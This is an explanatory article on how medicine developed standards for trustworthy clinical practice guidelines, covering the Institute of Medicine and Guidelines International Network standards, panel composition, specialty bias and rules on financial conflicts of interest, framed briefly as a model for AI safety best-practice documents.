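# Standards for trustworthy clinical guidelines, and what AI safety best-practice documents could take from them

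## What clinical guideline standards are and where they came from

A clinical practice guideline is a document of recommendations for patient care, such as whom to screen for a cancer or which drug to try first. No practising doctor can read all the research behind such choices, so a panel reads it and makes recommendations. Clinical guideline standards are rules for how the panel should do that work, meant to give clinicians who were not on the panel some reason to rely on the result. AI safety best-practice documents advise AI developers (the companies that train and deploy AI models) on how to test, secure, train or release models safely. Their readers need a similar reason to rely on them, and people in medicine have been working on this problem since about 1990.

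Later writers usually quote the definition in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which was part of the US National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the federal government. The report defines guidelines as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care" and requires them to be informed by a systematic review of the research and an assessment of the possible benefits and harms of each available treatment or test. A systematic review searches for and synthesizes all relevant studies using methods fixed in advance. In 1990 the Institute had asked only for "systematically developed statements" to help practitioners and patients decide on care. The newer definition excludes consensus statements and expert advice, which people had also been calling guidelines. The Institute's committee acknowledged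 that such documents may have value but did not cover them.

Insurers, health systems and courts use clinical guidelines, as do treating doctors. The Institute of Medicine describes how Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, consults guidelines when it decides what to cover, and how the Veterans Administration sometimes builds them into its electronic health records and derives performance measures from them. Courts may treat a guideline as the standard of care in a malpractice claim. Guidelines are not binding, but they can affect a hospital's income, because Medicare ties some hospital payments to the reporting of quality measures, many of which come from guidelines.

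Many kinds of organisation produce guidelines. The Institute's examples include medical specialty societies, disease charities, health plans, commercial firms, the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence. By 2010 the National Guideline Clearinghouse, an online collection supported by the US government, held nearly 2,700 guidelines.

### Why medicine wanted standards

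Many of these guidelines disagreed, and the Clearinghouse had identified at least 25 conditions with conflicting guidelines. In 2008 two American panels published advice on colorectal cancer screening within six months of each other. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a federally supported panel of generalists and methodologists, worked from a commissioned systematic review and did not recommend two newer tests, stool DNA testing and CT imaging of the colon. A joint panel of the American Cancer Society and two specialist groups supported both. Most of the joint panel's members were gastroenterologists and radiologists, whose specialties used the newer tests. The Institute of Medicine reports that some outside observers worried that anyone could have predicted each panel's recommendations from its membership.

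Panels can disagree in good faith when the evidence is thin, but readers could seldom tell whether panels were instead swayed by their own interests, because guideline bodies disclosed so little of their methods. Grilli and colleagues examined 431 guidelines that specialty societies had produced between 1988 and 1998. Of these, 88% did not describe how studies had been searched for, and 82% did not explicitly rate the strength of their recommendations. Only 22 guidelines, or 5%, met all three of the team's criteria.

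Disclosure of financial ties was no better. Choudhry and colleagues surveyed 100 guideline authors, who had worked on 37 guidelines, and found that 87% had a financial relationship with industry and 59% had one with a company whose products their guideline considered. Most respondents recalled no discussion or disclosure of such ties within the panel. A 2008 analysis of Clearinghouse summaries found that 47% listed financial disclosure as "Not stated".

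The case that drew most attention concerned anaemia in kidney disease. In 2006 the National Kidney Foundation raised the upper end of its target range for haemoglobin from 12 to 13 grams per decilitre. Doctors reach such targets with erythropoietin, a drug on which Medicare spent $1.8 billion in 2007. Amgen, a major manufacturer of the drug, was the guideline programme's principal sponsor, and its logo was on the front cover. Most panel members had financial or research ties to companies that made or marketed erythropoietin. Within a year two large trials and a meta-analysis linked the higher haemoglobin levels to more deaths and adverse events, with no cardiovascular benefit. Critics asked why the panel had not waited, since both trials were already complete when it published. The panel's defenders pointed to a standardised evidence review, internal and public reviews of the guideline, limits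 on members' contact with sponsors, and full disclosure of interests, the remedy that most people had been asking for.

### From the first instruments to the 2011 report

The US government had once tried writing guidelines itself. Congress created an agency for the purpose in 1989, and the Institute of Medicine produced reports for it in 1990 and 1992. The second report included the earliest instrument for appraising a guideline. The agency issued about 20 guidelines. In 1995, back surgeons objected to its advice on lower back pain, members of Congress threatened its funding, and it stopped writing guidelines. Hasenfeld and Shekelle later compared 17 of the agency's guidelines with successors on the same topics. All 17 were based on systematic reviews and came from multidisciplinary panels. Among the successors, 60% were based on systematic reviews and 40% came from multidisciplinary panels.

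In Europe, researchers developed a tool for readers to appraise guidelines. A project with European Union funding brought together people from 12 countries, who started with a list of 82 items from earlier instruments and the literature (Grol, Cluzeau and Burgers, 2003, *Clinical practice guidelines*). The project produced the AGREE instrument (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation) in 2003. Its revision, AGREE II, has 23 items in six domains. *The AGREE Enterprise* (Makarski and Brouwers, 2014) dates the revision to 2009, but according to the AGREE website it dates from 2010 and the items have not changed since.

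Congress took up the subject again in the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of July 2008, which directed the health secretary to commission two studies from the Institute of Medicine, one on methods for systematic reviews and one on methods for guidelines. The contract followed in July 2009 and the guideline report in 2011. According to the report's preface, the committee had expected more or less to update the state of the art. But it found that guideline bodies used widely varying procedures and that no existing set of standards covered everything that mattered, so the Institute wrote its own.

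The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline bodies founded in 2002 that now has 119 member organisations, published its own standards for clinical guidelines in April 2012. In 2015 it added nine principles on conflicts of interest.

### The eight standards and the Network's eleven components

The Institute's committee defined a standard as a process, action or procedure it considered essential to scientifically valid, transparent and reproducible results. Its eight standards contain 20 numbered sub-standards. The Network's version, *Guidelines International Network* (Qaseem, Forland and colleagues, 2012), lists eleven "key components", nine of which have a rough counterpart among the Institute's standards.

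| Institute of Medicine standard (2011) | Sub-standards | In plain terms | Nearest Network component (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | 1 | The guideline body makes public how it produced and funded the guideline. | Methods; financial support |
| 2. Conflict of interest | 4 | Candidates declare their interests before selection, members give up affected investments, and members with conflicts stay in the minority. | Conflicts of interest |
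| 3. Panel composition | 3 | Clinicians, methodologists and people whom the guideline will affect, patients among them, sit on the panel. | Composition of the group |
| 4. Link to systematic reviews | 2 | The panel uses systematic reviews that meet the Institute's companion standards, and confers with the review team on any review made for the guideline. | Evidence reviews |
| 5. Evidence and strength | 1 | For each recommendation the panel explains its reasoning and rates both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the advice. | Rating of evidence and recommendations |
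| 6. Wording | 2 | The panel states the exact action and circumstances, and words strong recommendations so that others can check compliance. | Guideline recommendations |
| 7. External review | 4 | Outside experts, organisations, patients and the public comment on a draft, and the panel records why it did or did not change the text. | Peer review and consultation |
| 8. Updating | 3 | The guideline body dates the guideline, follows new research and revises when important recommendations need it. | Expiration and updating |

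The number of sub-standards doesn't reliably show how much work a standard requires. Standard 5 has only one, but it requires the panel to provide six things for every recommendation: the benefits and harms, a summary of the evidence and its gaps, the role of values and experience, a rating of certainty, a rating of strength, and an explanation of any disagreement.

The committee considered all eight standards essential to a trustworthy guideline, though it accepted that some guideline bodies would need time to adopt them. It also allowed for fields with little research. A systematic review that finds no high-quality studies still satisfies standard 4, and the panel must then state, under standard 5, what its recommendation is based on.

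Two of the Network's components, on scope and the decision process, have no counterpart in the Institute's list. Under these, a guideline body should specify the guideline's objectives and the questions it addresses. It should also decide, before work starts, how its panel will reach consensus, and it should define a quorum. The Institute required panels to describe their disagreements but set no rule for resolving them. This gap is surprising, because a panel that chooses its voting rule late can choose it knowing which result it will produce.

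Qaseem and colleagues are more practical on several points. They recommend a neutral chair, who need not be an expert on the topic and may do better without an expert's prior opinions. They suggest a panel of 10 to 20 members, a range based only on experience because they knew of no good evidence on panel size. They want each guideline to have an expiry date or a stated process for updating, and they include costs, where possible, among the grounds for a recommendation.

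In other respects, the Network's standards demand less than the Institute's. The Institute would have members sell affected investments and would cap the share of members with conflicts. The Network requires only that members disclose conflicts and that the guideline body explain how it resolved each one, excluding members from the relevant discussions if necessary. It also does not require guideline bodies to publish a draft for general comment. Qaseem and colleagues wrote that many guideline bodies found lists as long as the Institute's "aspirational but infeasible to follow in entirety", and the Network wanted minimum criteria that a modestly funded group could meet. Money was a constraint, as a 2003 survey put the average cost of one American guideline at $200,000 before dissemination. The Network chose its components by informal consensus, although its paper credits formal methods with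 less biased results, and offered them as the start of a debate.

Neither list came with enforcement. The Network did not require guidelines to meet its criteria to enter its library. The Institute recommended that the health secretary set up a voluntary scheme to certify guideline bodies' procedures.

### Making, appraising and reporting a guideline

The Institute's and the Network's lists are development standards, which a guideline body reads before it begins and plans its work to meet. AGREE II is an appraisal instrument for scoring how a finished guideline was developed. A reporting checklist is narrower than either and lists what the guideline body should write down, whatever methods it chose. The Institute's example is the Conference on Guideline Standardization checklist, which Shiffman and colleagues published in 2003 with a warning against judging a guideline's quality by it alone.

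In practice the uses overlap. Guideline bodies use appraisal instruments as reminders while they write, and appraisers depend on good reporting because they can score only what they can read. They will therefore underrate a careful panel that documents little, and may overrate a careless one with a well-written methods section.

One review found 22 appraisal instruments that had appeared since 1995, half of them based on the Institute of Medicine's 1992 tool. A later review, cited in *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (2017), found 40. These instruments had not solved the problem. The Institute complained that they were used only after a guideline was published, and that most dealt with process and format and paid little attention to the underlying evidence. The AGREE developers had acknowledged in 2003 that their original instrument did not assess a guideline's clinical content or the quality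 of its evidence.

### What "trustworthy" means

The Institute's own standards do ask panels to grade their evidence, but they too are rules of procedure. The committee listed six attributes of a trustworthy guideline: a systematic review, a knowledgeable and mixed panel, attention to patient subgroups and preferences, an open process that limits bias, clear reasoning with ratings, and revision when the evidence changes. The list does not include correctness. In 1990 the Institute had named "validity" as a separate attribute, meaning that following the guideline leads to the health and cost outcomes the panel projected. Readers can inspect a guideline's procedure when it is published, before anyone can observe those outcomes.

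A guideline's advice can be correct even when the process behind it is flawed. In 2006 the Infectious Diseases Society of America advised against antibiotics for patients whose symptoms persisted six months or more after standard treatment for Lyme disease. Connecticut's attorney general, an active supporter of Lyme patient advocates, opened an antitrust investigation. He criticized how the society had picked its panel, the members' conflicts of interest and the lack of any way for outsiders to contribute. After nearly 18 months and $250,000 in legal fees, the society agreed to a fresh review by a new panel, overseen by a jointly appointed ombudsman. The new panel unanimously upheld the 2006 recommendations. The society had been in a poor position to defend them because its guideline didn't describe how it chose the panel or developed the text.

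A good process can also end in a wrong recommendation. The studies may be few or misleading, and a panel that follows every rule still has to weigh one outcome against another. Tim Byers, who sat on the joint colorectal panel, said of the Task Force's orderly, quantitative method that "some of those key aspects are judgment calls". The Institute's standards require the panel to state such judgements in writing, where a reader who disagrees can find them.

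In 2011, it had not yet been shown that panels that work this way give better advice. The committee had observational evidence that guideline bodies with a set procedure tend to produce higher-quality guidelines, but no experiments on whether patients then receive better care. It therefore asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to pilot-test the standards, estimate their reliability and validity, and measure their effect on patients' outcomes.

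## Choosing the members of a guideline panel

The third of the Institute of Medicine's eight standards requires a panel to have a balanced mix of clinicians, methodologists and people the guideline will affect. The panel should include both a current or former patient and a patient advocate or representative of a patient organisation, at least when it frames its questions and reviews the draft. The guideline body should help these members take part effectively, for instance by training them to appraise evidence.

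The standard lets the guideline body choose the order of work. A natural order is to settle the scope, list the kinds of knowledge needed and the groups the guideline will affect, recruit a chair and members to match, and then train those who need it.

The Institute had argued in 1990 that mixed panels are more likely to find all the relevant evidence, notice practical problems, and make the professions that must use the guideline feel that it is theirs. Few panels had been mixed. Shaneyfelt and colleagues found that only 26% of 279 guidelines specified who had taken part and what their expertise was. Grilli and colleagues found signs of contributions from more than one discipline in 28% of the specialty-society guidelines they examined.

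### From scope to membership

A recent Australasian guideline on bronchiolitis shows how scope determines membership. This chest infection puts more infants in hospital in Australia and New Zealand than any other condition. In 2022 a network of emergency researchers began to update its 2016 guideline, and extended it to cover intensive care, infants who also have the COVID-19 virus, and vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *Methodology of the Updated and Expanded Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* (Loveys, Tavender and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two leaders first set up an advisory group of seven doctors and nurses and three methodologists. They then added 19 clinical and academic experts, whose fields included intensive care, immunology, neonatology and general practice. The members came from both regional hospitals and large specialist ones.

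A guideline body can't choose a panel until someone has fixed the scope, but whoever fixes the scope decides which questions the panel will never discuss. The bronchiolitis guideline's leaders dealt with this by drafting a list of questions, which the advisory group refined and the larger committee settled by vote.

In 2018, Dutch obstetricians began a pilot project with colleagues from Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom. The chair and one other member chose the eight clinical questions without broad consultation. In *Development and Updating of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, van der Lee, Mostovaya and colleagues (2026) list this among the project's problems and recommend a standard procedure that includes patients.

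According to WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* page, a panel needs experts on the subject, methodologists, policy makers and the guideline's intended users, with a balance of genders and regions.

### What each member contributes

The chair's main job is to see that everyone gets heard. The Institute of Medicine cites NICE, England's national guideline body, which preferred a neutral non-specialist as chair, as did the Guidelines International Network. The Institute's own committee was less strict and suggested that two people might share the post, for example a subspecialist and a generalist. At NICE the chair also approves the draft guideline for consultation and advises on the replies to comments.

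Poor chairing can spoil a well-chosen panel. A determined minority may exploit small divisions among the rest, the group may talk itself into a more extreme position than its members held individually, or members may want unanimity so much that they neglect the evidence. Standard 3 requires a multidisciplinary panel, which makes the chair's job harder. The Institute considered such panels particularly prone to these failures because their members differ in professional status and specialist knowledge.

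Formal methods offer some protection. In a Delphi process, for instance, members answer questionnaires privately and then see how the whole group responded. Two reviews found that formal methods generally did at least as well as informal discussion, but did not establish which formal method was best. The committee set no standard on group process because it could think of none that would suit every panel.

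Clinicians know how care works in practice, and specialists may also know details of how a study was run that its published report leaves out. Generalists see patients whom specialists never meet. The obstetric pilot had trouble recruiting some of these members. Only one midwife took part, and paediatric organisations did not answer requests to nominate a neonatologist, a doctor who treats newborns. According to van der Lee and colleagues, the lack of a neonatologist caused difficulties when the draft went out for comment. Several of the questions concerned steroids given before birth to help the baby, so the panel had no one from the specialty that would care for those babies.

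Methodologists find and synthesize the studies, present them in a form the panel can use, and keep checking that the recommendations follow from the evidence. The workload alone would be hard for busy clinicians to take on. For the bronchiolitis update, the team screened 13,932 new articles and synthesized the results of 431. But methodologists can't do the whole job. *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health* (2013), a study of groups like NICE's, describes clinical and lay members as necessary for interpreting research in the settings where people will apply it.

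### Size and voting

Most panels have 10 to 20 members, the range the Network suggests, and draw on three to five disciplines, according to the Institute of Medicine. The research it cites supports the lower half of that range. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the reliability of a group's judgements probably falls quickly below about six members and improves little above 12. Rosenfeld and Shiffman warned that groups of more than 12 to 15 may not function well. Panels run by the RAND method, a procedure for rating when a treatment is appropriate, have nine members. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes the nine as five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates.

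NICE's *Decision-making committees* chapter allows a committee to be formed from a standing group with topic experts added. The committee may also invite co-opted members for part of a guideline, who join fully in discussion but cannot vote and do not count towards the quorum. All full members have equal status, including lay members. The standing orders in NICE's *Tools and resources* require at least two lay members and specify that members sit for their expertise and do not represent their organisations. Chairs and core members of standing committees usually serve three years, and NICE's policy on *Appointments to advisory bodies* limits anyone to ten years on the same committee.

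The US Preventive Services Task Force also has a standing membership. In September 2025 it had 16 members on four-year terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*. The law requires only that members have "appropriate expertise", and directs them to be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. The health secretary appoints them, so the panel's balance depends heavily on one official.

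Panels usually try to agree before they vote. WHO's *Introduction to guidelines*, a set of training slides, defines consensus as general agreement and allows the guideline to record minor disagreements in its remarks. If the panel can't agree, a two-thirds majority decides, by a show of hands or anonymously, as the chair prefers. The bronchiolitis panel set its threshold at 80% and applied it to the choice of questions and outcomes as well as to the recommendations.

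The voting threshold affects how much the panel's composition matters. On a panel of 15, a two-thirds rule requires ten votes, so six opponents can block a recommendation. An 80% rule requires 12, so four can block it. Loveys and colleagues describe their threshold as a protection against conflicts of interest. It does keep a few members from pushing a recommendation through, but it doesn't keep them from blocking one, so a single well-represented specialty could hold a veto.

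### How specialty affects recommendations

A good deal of evidence supports the concern about such blocs. Hutchings and Raine reviewed 22 studies of how a panel member's specialty or profession affected formal consensus judgements. Members who performed a procedure tended to rate it appropriate in more situations than members who did not. In five further comparisons, mixed groups were generally more conservative than groups from one discipline. For six surgical procedures, Kahan and colleagues found that primary care providers judged 10% to 42% of cases inappropriate for surgery when the specialists who operated had judged them appropriate.

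An advantage of these studies, which the Institute of Medicine cites, is that people from different specialties often judged the same cases. The studies do not show who was right. Surgeons may overrate surgery, or they may know better than family doctors what it can achieve.

Evidence from finished guidelines is much thinner. Norris, Burda and colleagues (2012), in *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines*, looked for guidelines on mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer) in women aged 40 to 49 at average risk. They found 12 from January 2005 to June 2011, with 178 physician authors. The guidelines divided as follows.

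| | Recommended routine screening | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Panels with a radiologist | 5 | 0 |
| Panels without a radiologist | 3 | 4 |

All five panels with a radiologist favoured routine screening, compared with three of the seven without one. Cochrane's systematic review, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, puts the relative risk at 2.10, meaning that panels with radiologists recommended routine screening about twice as often. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77, so panels with radiologists could be anywhere from slightly less likely to nearly five times as likely to recommend it.

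The interval is this wide because there were only 12 guidelines, so each one has a large effect on the result, and further statistical analysis can't fix that. If radiologists had no influence and the five panels that included them were distributed at random among the 12, all five would be on the side favoring routine screening about 7% of the time. If one of those five panels had decided the other way, a result at least as lopsided would occur by chance about 25% of the time.

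A larger sample would not show what caused the pattern either. A radiology society that already supports screening will probably appoint radiologists and recommend the test, even if the radiologists change no one's mind. In *Conflicting guidelines for screening mammography*, an earlier report of the same study, Burda, Holmer and colleagues acknowledge that their data were observational and that they studied few guidelines.

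Two other results from the study are consistent with this one. Primary care physicians made up 38% of the authors on panels that recommended routine screening and 90% on those that did not. Panels were also more likely to recommend routine screening when the lead author had published more on breast disease. All three comparisons use the same 12 guidelines, though, so together they are weaker evidence than three separate studies would be.

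In *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*, Raichand, Dunn and colleagues (2017) classed 59 conclusions from 50 systematic reviews by the profession of each review's authors, using the corresponding author's profession where these were mixed. Clinicians' conclusions favoured mammography in 12 of 19 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for other authors, most of whom worked in public health, epidemiology or statistics. This suggests that profession can affect how people read the evidence before any panel meets, although the study compared clinicians with non-clinicians and provides little evidence about radiologists in particular.

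Payments from industry do not obviously explain the split over mammography. Yee's *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?* reports a study led by Tyler Combs of Oklahoma State University. It found that financial conflicts were equally rare among guideline authors whether their guidelines were conservative or favoured earlier or more frequent screening. Specialty remains the likelier explanation, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the older studies of panel judgements, and the 12 guidelines at most illustrate it.

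### Viewpoints and conflicts of interest

If specialists do lean towards what they know, a guideline body has to decide whether that is a conflict of interest. Some experts on guidelines think it can be, and would manage it much like a financial conflict. The Institute of Medicine agreed, and counted any academic activity as an intellectual conflict if it could attach a person to a point of view strongly enough to affect their judgement of a specific recommendation. Its examples include writing a paper or working on a research grant that bears directly on the recommendation.

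Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, tell readers to look for professional and intellectual conflicts as well as financial ones. A researcher who has spent 20 years on a treatment stands to lose reputation if the panel rejects it, and that can distort judgement even when no payment is involved. On this view, the member should declare the interest and, if it is serious enough, withdraw from the discussion or the vote. Lima and colleagues concede that the evidence for harm from intellectual conflicts is limited and rests largely on the breast-screening study. Cochrane found no other study of non-financial interests in guidelines and judged the effect of such interests uncertain.

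The opposing view is that training, published opinions and professional loyalties are viewpoints rather than conflicts of interest, and that a panel should balance them by including people with different ones. Members can't give up a specialty the way they can sell shares. Almost anyone who knows a subject well has published on it or practises in it, so treating all of this as a conflict would leave few experts eligible. It would also weaken the rules on financial conflicts. If every member had something to declare, a consulting fee from a manufacturer would be one entry in a long list, and a guideline body could say that everyone on its panel has conflicts of some kind.

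Both sides accept the specialty studies' finding that professions differ, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between them. The finding that mixed groups are more conservative gives some support to balancing, but those studies did not compare balancing with recusal.

Treating clinical income as a financial interest settles part of the disagreement. The Institute classes clinical services as a direct financial interest when they supply a substantial part of a member's earnings. A radiologist who earns a living from mammograms therefore has money at stake as well as a viewpoint, and the panel can apply its financial rules without deciding whether being a radiologist is itself a conflict. The rest of the disagreement mostly concerns published work, which any reader can look up. Recusal makes sense when the panel has to judge a member's own trial. For opinions in general, a balance of views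 on the panel seems better, because recusing everyone who has an opinion would remove the knowledge the panel was recruited for.

### Patients and members of the public

A panel balanced across professions can still leave out patients. The Institute wanted patient members partly because they can resist recommendations that serve a specialty's interests. Their presence also assures outsiders that professionals did not decide everything in private, and they may weigh outcomes differently from physicians. Devereaux and colleagues compared physicians with patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke. The patients cared more than the physicians about avoiding a stroke and less about avoiding bleeding, the main danger of the drugs that prevent one. A panel of physicians alone might therefore recommend a balance between these risks that doesn't suit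 the people taking the drug.

A seat on the panel is only one way to involve patients. The bronchiolitis guideline had consumer input, but its 29 panel members were all clinical or methods experts. *Community engagement in health guidelines and other normative products* (Bohren, Zahroh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 258 studies, mostly from high-income countries, and found that guideline bodies typically used surveys, workshops or panel membership. The bodies used these methods most often to learn about priorities and values, and less often to define the scope. That is a weakness by the Institute's standard, under which framing the questions is one of the two stages where patients must at least take part. But the review excluded reports of panels with only one or two community members, so it may miss many that met the minimum.

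Appointing a patient to a guideline panel does not ensure that the patient can contribute. Van Wersch and Eccles observed several ways of involving patients in a guideline programme in the north of England. Individual patients on a panel seldom spoke and struggled with the technical language. They contributed most on patient education, but the panel did not act on what they said. A workshop took more resources but gave staff time to explain the technical parts, and patients made relevant suggestions. An advocate who was used to talking with health professionals was confident enough to speak on the panel. But an advocate may also represent an organisation's position or have a conflict of interest from its industry funding. In the obstetric pilot, only the Netherlands had structured patient participation from the start, and van der Lee and colleagues recommend funding and clear guidance for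 patient representatives from every country.

People in the field question training more directly than any other part of the standard. In the survey reported in *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* (Wolfkiel, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), panel composition had the least support of the eight standards. One respondent asked, "do patients really need to be able to appraise the evidence?" This respondent considered patient representation vital but argued that a patient's expertise lies in living with the condition and would be more useful in developing questions, discussing outcomes and planning how to put the guideline into practice.

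The objection is sound if it means that patients should not have to grade trials, which is the methodologists' job. But the standard calls for training that helps patients take part, and members with a vote have to understand what the panel is voting on. If they can't tell a well-supported benefit from a doubtful one, they will find it hard to say whether the benefit is worth the risk of harm, and harder still to challenge a specialist who overstates it. A guideline body that gives patients an equal vote, as NICE does, should therefore teach them enough to understand the evidence behind each vote, though a body that uses them only as advisers on questions and outcomes could reasonably skip most of this training.

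The effect of training is not known. The Institute relied partly on principles that Telford and colleagues drew up for involving consumers in research, a related but different task. A survey by the Guidelines International Network's working group on patient involvement found too few evaluations to show when involvement works best.

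## Disclosing and managing financial conflicts of interest

A guideline body can't balance payments as easily as it can balance opposing opinions on a panel, because most of the money comes from companies that want their products recommended. The rules on money therefore rely on declaring interests and on limiting what people with conflicts may do.

Under the definition that Lima and colleagues quote, a past, present or expected interest becomes a conflict only when it creates a serious risk of distorting someone's judgement in a particular task. A cardiologist with shares in a maker of hip implants has an interest, but probably no conflict on a panel about blood pressure. A direct financial conflict arises from money or assets received from a party that a recommendation could help or harm, such as the maker of a drug under review.

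The table compares the Institute of Medicine's second standard with the nine principles that the Guidelines International Network published in 2015. Six of the nine appear in the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015). Indirect conflicts are those that don't come from payments, such as academic or professional ones.

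| Step | Institute of Medicine, standard 2 | Network principles, with their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Candidates declare current and planned activities in writing before selection (2.1). | Members use standard forms (3). One definition of a conflict applies to every member, and the guideline body settles it before it forms the panel (2). |
| Judgement | Members discuss their conflicts, and each explains how theirs could affect the work (2.2). | An oversight committee writes and applies the rules (9). |
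| Exclusion | Members have no conflicts where possible, and those who do are at most a minority (2.4). | The body makes every possible effort to leave out people with direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts (1). |
| Divestment | Members sell affected investments and stay out of affected companies' marketing and advisory boards (2.3). | No rule |
| Chair | No chair or co-chair has a conflict (2.4). | The same, but if a conflicted chair is unavoidable, a co-chair without conflicts leads the panel (6). |
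| Recusal | No rule | Experts with conflicts may discuss individual topics if the body balances the opinions it hears (7). Nobody with a direct financial conflict decides a recommendation's direction or strength (8). |
| Renewal | No rule | Members update their declarations at each meeting and at regular intervals (5). |
| Publication | No rule | The body publishes interests where users can easily find them (4). |
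| Funders | Funders have no role in developing the guideline (2.4). | No rule |

The Institute and the Network differ mainly on who may decide recommendations. The Institute tolerates a minority of members with conflicts and does not stop them from voting, but the Network bars anyone with a direct financial conflict from deciding whether a recommendation is for or against a treatment, and how strong it is.

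### Declaring interests

The Institute of Medicine wants candidates to declare consulting fees, paid board seats, paid expert testimony, industry-funded research, patents, royalties and shares, as well as family members' financial interests. The rule also covers plans, such as consulting for a manufacturer next year, and applies to patient representatives. NHMRC's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest*, guidance from Australia's national medical research council, adds travel and hospitality, and warns that some non-profit funders count too, such as a foundation linked to the tobacco company Philip Morris. The Network's form, which its chair completed in Schünemann (2025), *Declaration of Interests*, covers employers in the current year and the three calendar years before it.

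Both sets of rules call for candidates to declare their interests before the panel is formed. At that stage a convenor can choose someone else, but later the convenor would have to ask a colleague to leave. Seven of the 19 policies that Morciano, Basevi and colleagues (2016) examined in *Policies on Conflicts of Interest in Health Care Guideline Development* did not make clear whether declaration was a condition of membership.

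Guideline bodies also differ on which interests members must declare. Khabsa, Itani and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline organizations' guidance documents paper 5*, studied the public documents of 133 guideline bodies. Of the conflict policies they found, 60% required members to declare only relevant interests. This reduces paperwork, but it lets members make the first decision about whether their own interests are relevant. A consultant who sincerely believes a fee is unrelated to the guideline won't declare it, so nobody else can judge whether it is relevant.

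A minimum sum for declaration creates a similar problem. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, describes a study of American doctors who had accepted meals worth $20 or less from companies promoting particular drugs. In all four drug classes studied, these doctors prescribed the promoted drug at a higher rate. Doctors who already liked the drug may have been more willing to accept the meal, so the study doesn't show that the meals changed what they prescribed. In a randomized trial with medical students, small items carrying a drug's brand name improved attitudes to the drug at one school but worsened them at another, which restricted drug marketing. Still, declaring a small payment takes little effort, so a guideline body can ask people to declare all payments and keep a higher threshold for excluding them.

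### Deciding which interests are conflicts

After candidates declare their interests, someone has to decide which interests matter. The Institute has members explain their conflicts to one another, while the Network has an oversight committee set and apply the rules.

One reason to prefer a committee is that people are poor judges of their own independence. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which 7% of guideline authors thought their own industry ties influenced their recommendations, while 19% thought such ties influenced their colleagues' recommendations. Part of that gap may exist because each author was judging only one self but several colleagues. Still, a system in which members clear themselves depends on the 7% figure being accurate.

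The committee also needs a test for what counts as a conflict of interest. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* (Xun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 guideline manuals, using searches up to September 2021, and quotes definitions from them. NICE's test is whether a reasonable person would consider someone's judgement impaired or influenced by an interest. The American Society of Clinical Oncology lists conflicts, including compensation of $5,000 or more in a calendar year from one affected company. NICE's test can deal with cases nobody foresaw, but two committees may apply it differently. The society's threshold is easy to check, though a consultant paid $4,900 would fall just below it.

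Many guideline bodies don't state how they decide whether a declared interest is a conflict. Xun and colleagues analysed 54 conflict policies and found that only 19 defined a conflict and 34 called for an assessment of what people had declared. Khabsa and colleagues found that 55% of policies included an assessment, but few of those gave specific criteria.

The assessor should also be independent of the panel. At the World Health Organization, the officer responsible for the guideline and that officer's director review the declarations, consulting the ethics office if necessary. These officials are outside the panel, but they have a guideline to finish and may be reluctant to lose a well-known expert. Xun and colleagues recommend a committee whose members have no conflicts. If a guideline body depends on industry money, a conflict-free committee of its own staff may not be enough, and outsiders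 would be more convincing.

An assessor can limit a member's role without excluding them entirely. The American College of Physicians grades conflicts as low, moderate or high. A member with a low-level conflict takes part fully, one with a moderate-level conflict may join the discussion but not vote or write the guideline, and one with a high-level conflict may not do any of these. Manuals that sorted conflicts into categories most often did so by severity. The Public Health Agency of Canada (PHAC) has an online toolkit to help guideline bodies apply the Network's principles. It includes sample declaration forms and points to examples of how various organisations would treat hypothetical interests, which a new committee can compare with its own cases.

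### Exclusion, divestment, chairs and funders

The Institute of Medicine prefers a panel with no conflicts. Experts who have conflicts and unique knowledge can advise the panel as consultants or review its drafts. The Institute allows members with conflicts only when the panel could not do its work without them, for instance when it needs specialists who earn much of their income from the service under review. These members must be a minority, but the Institute does not say how small, so seven out of 15 would comply. The Network's trustees also accepted that some panels cannot avoid conflicts.

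Divestment works well for shares, because members who have sold them no longer have a stake in the price. It can't undo last year's consulting fee, and a member who received one may hope for another. The Institute partly addresses this by having members stay out of the marketing activities and advisory boards of affected companies. Members can keep other consulting and research contracts, but these are treated as conflicts, and anyone who holds one counts towards the minority of members allowed to have conflicts.

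Few guideline bodies require divestment. *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) covers the policies of 36 bodies that each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. Six policies met the divestment standard, 16 limited members with conflicts to a minority, and 15 required every chair and co-chair to be free of conflicts. Seven others allowed a chair with a conflict if another chair had none, much like the Network's exception.

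Bodies did not always follow their own rules. Brems and colleagues checked up to five guidelines from each body against the members' declarations. Of the 16 bodies with a minority rule, 12 had broken it at least once, and 10 of the 15 with a chair rule had broken that. These figures may be somewhat too high because the team counted every declared interest, including any the body had considered irrelevant. But an earlier study, *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016), found a similar pattern. Of 41 bodies that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members declared ties to biomedical companies.

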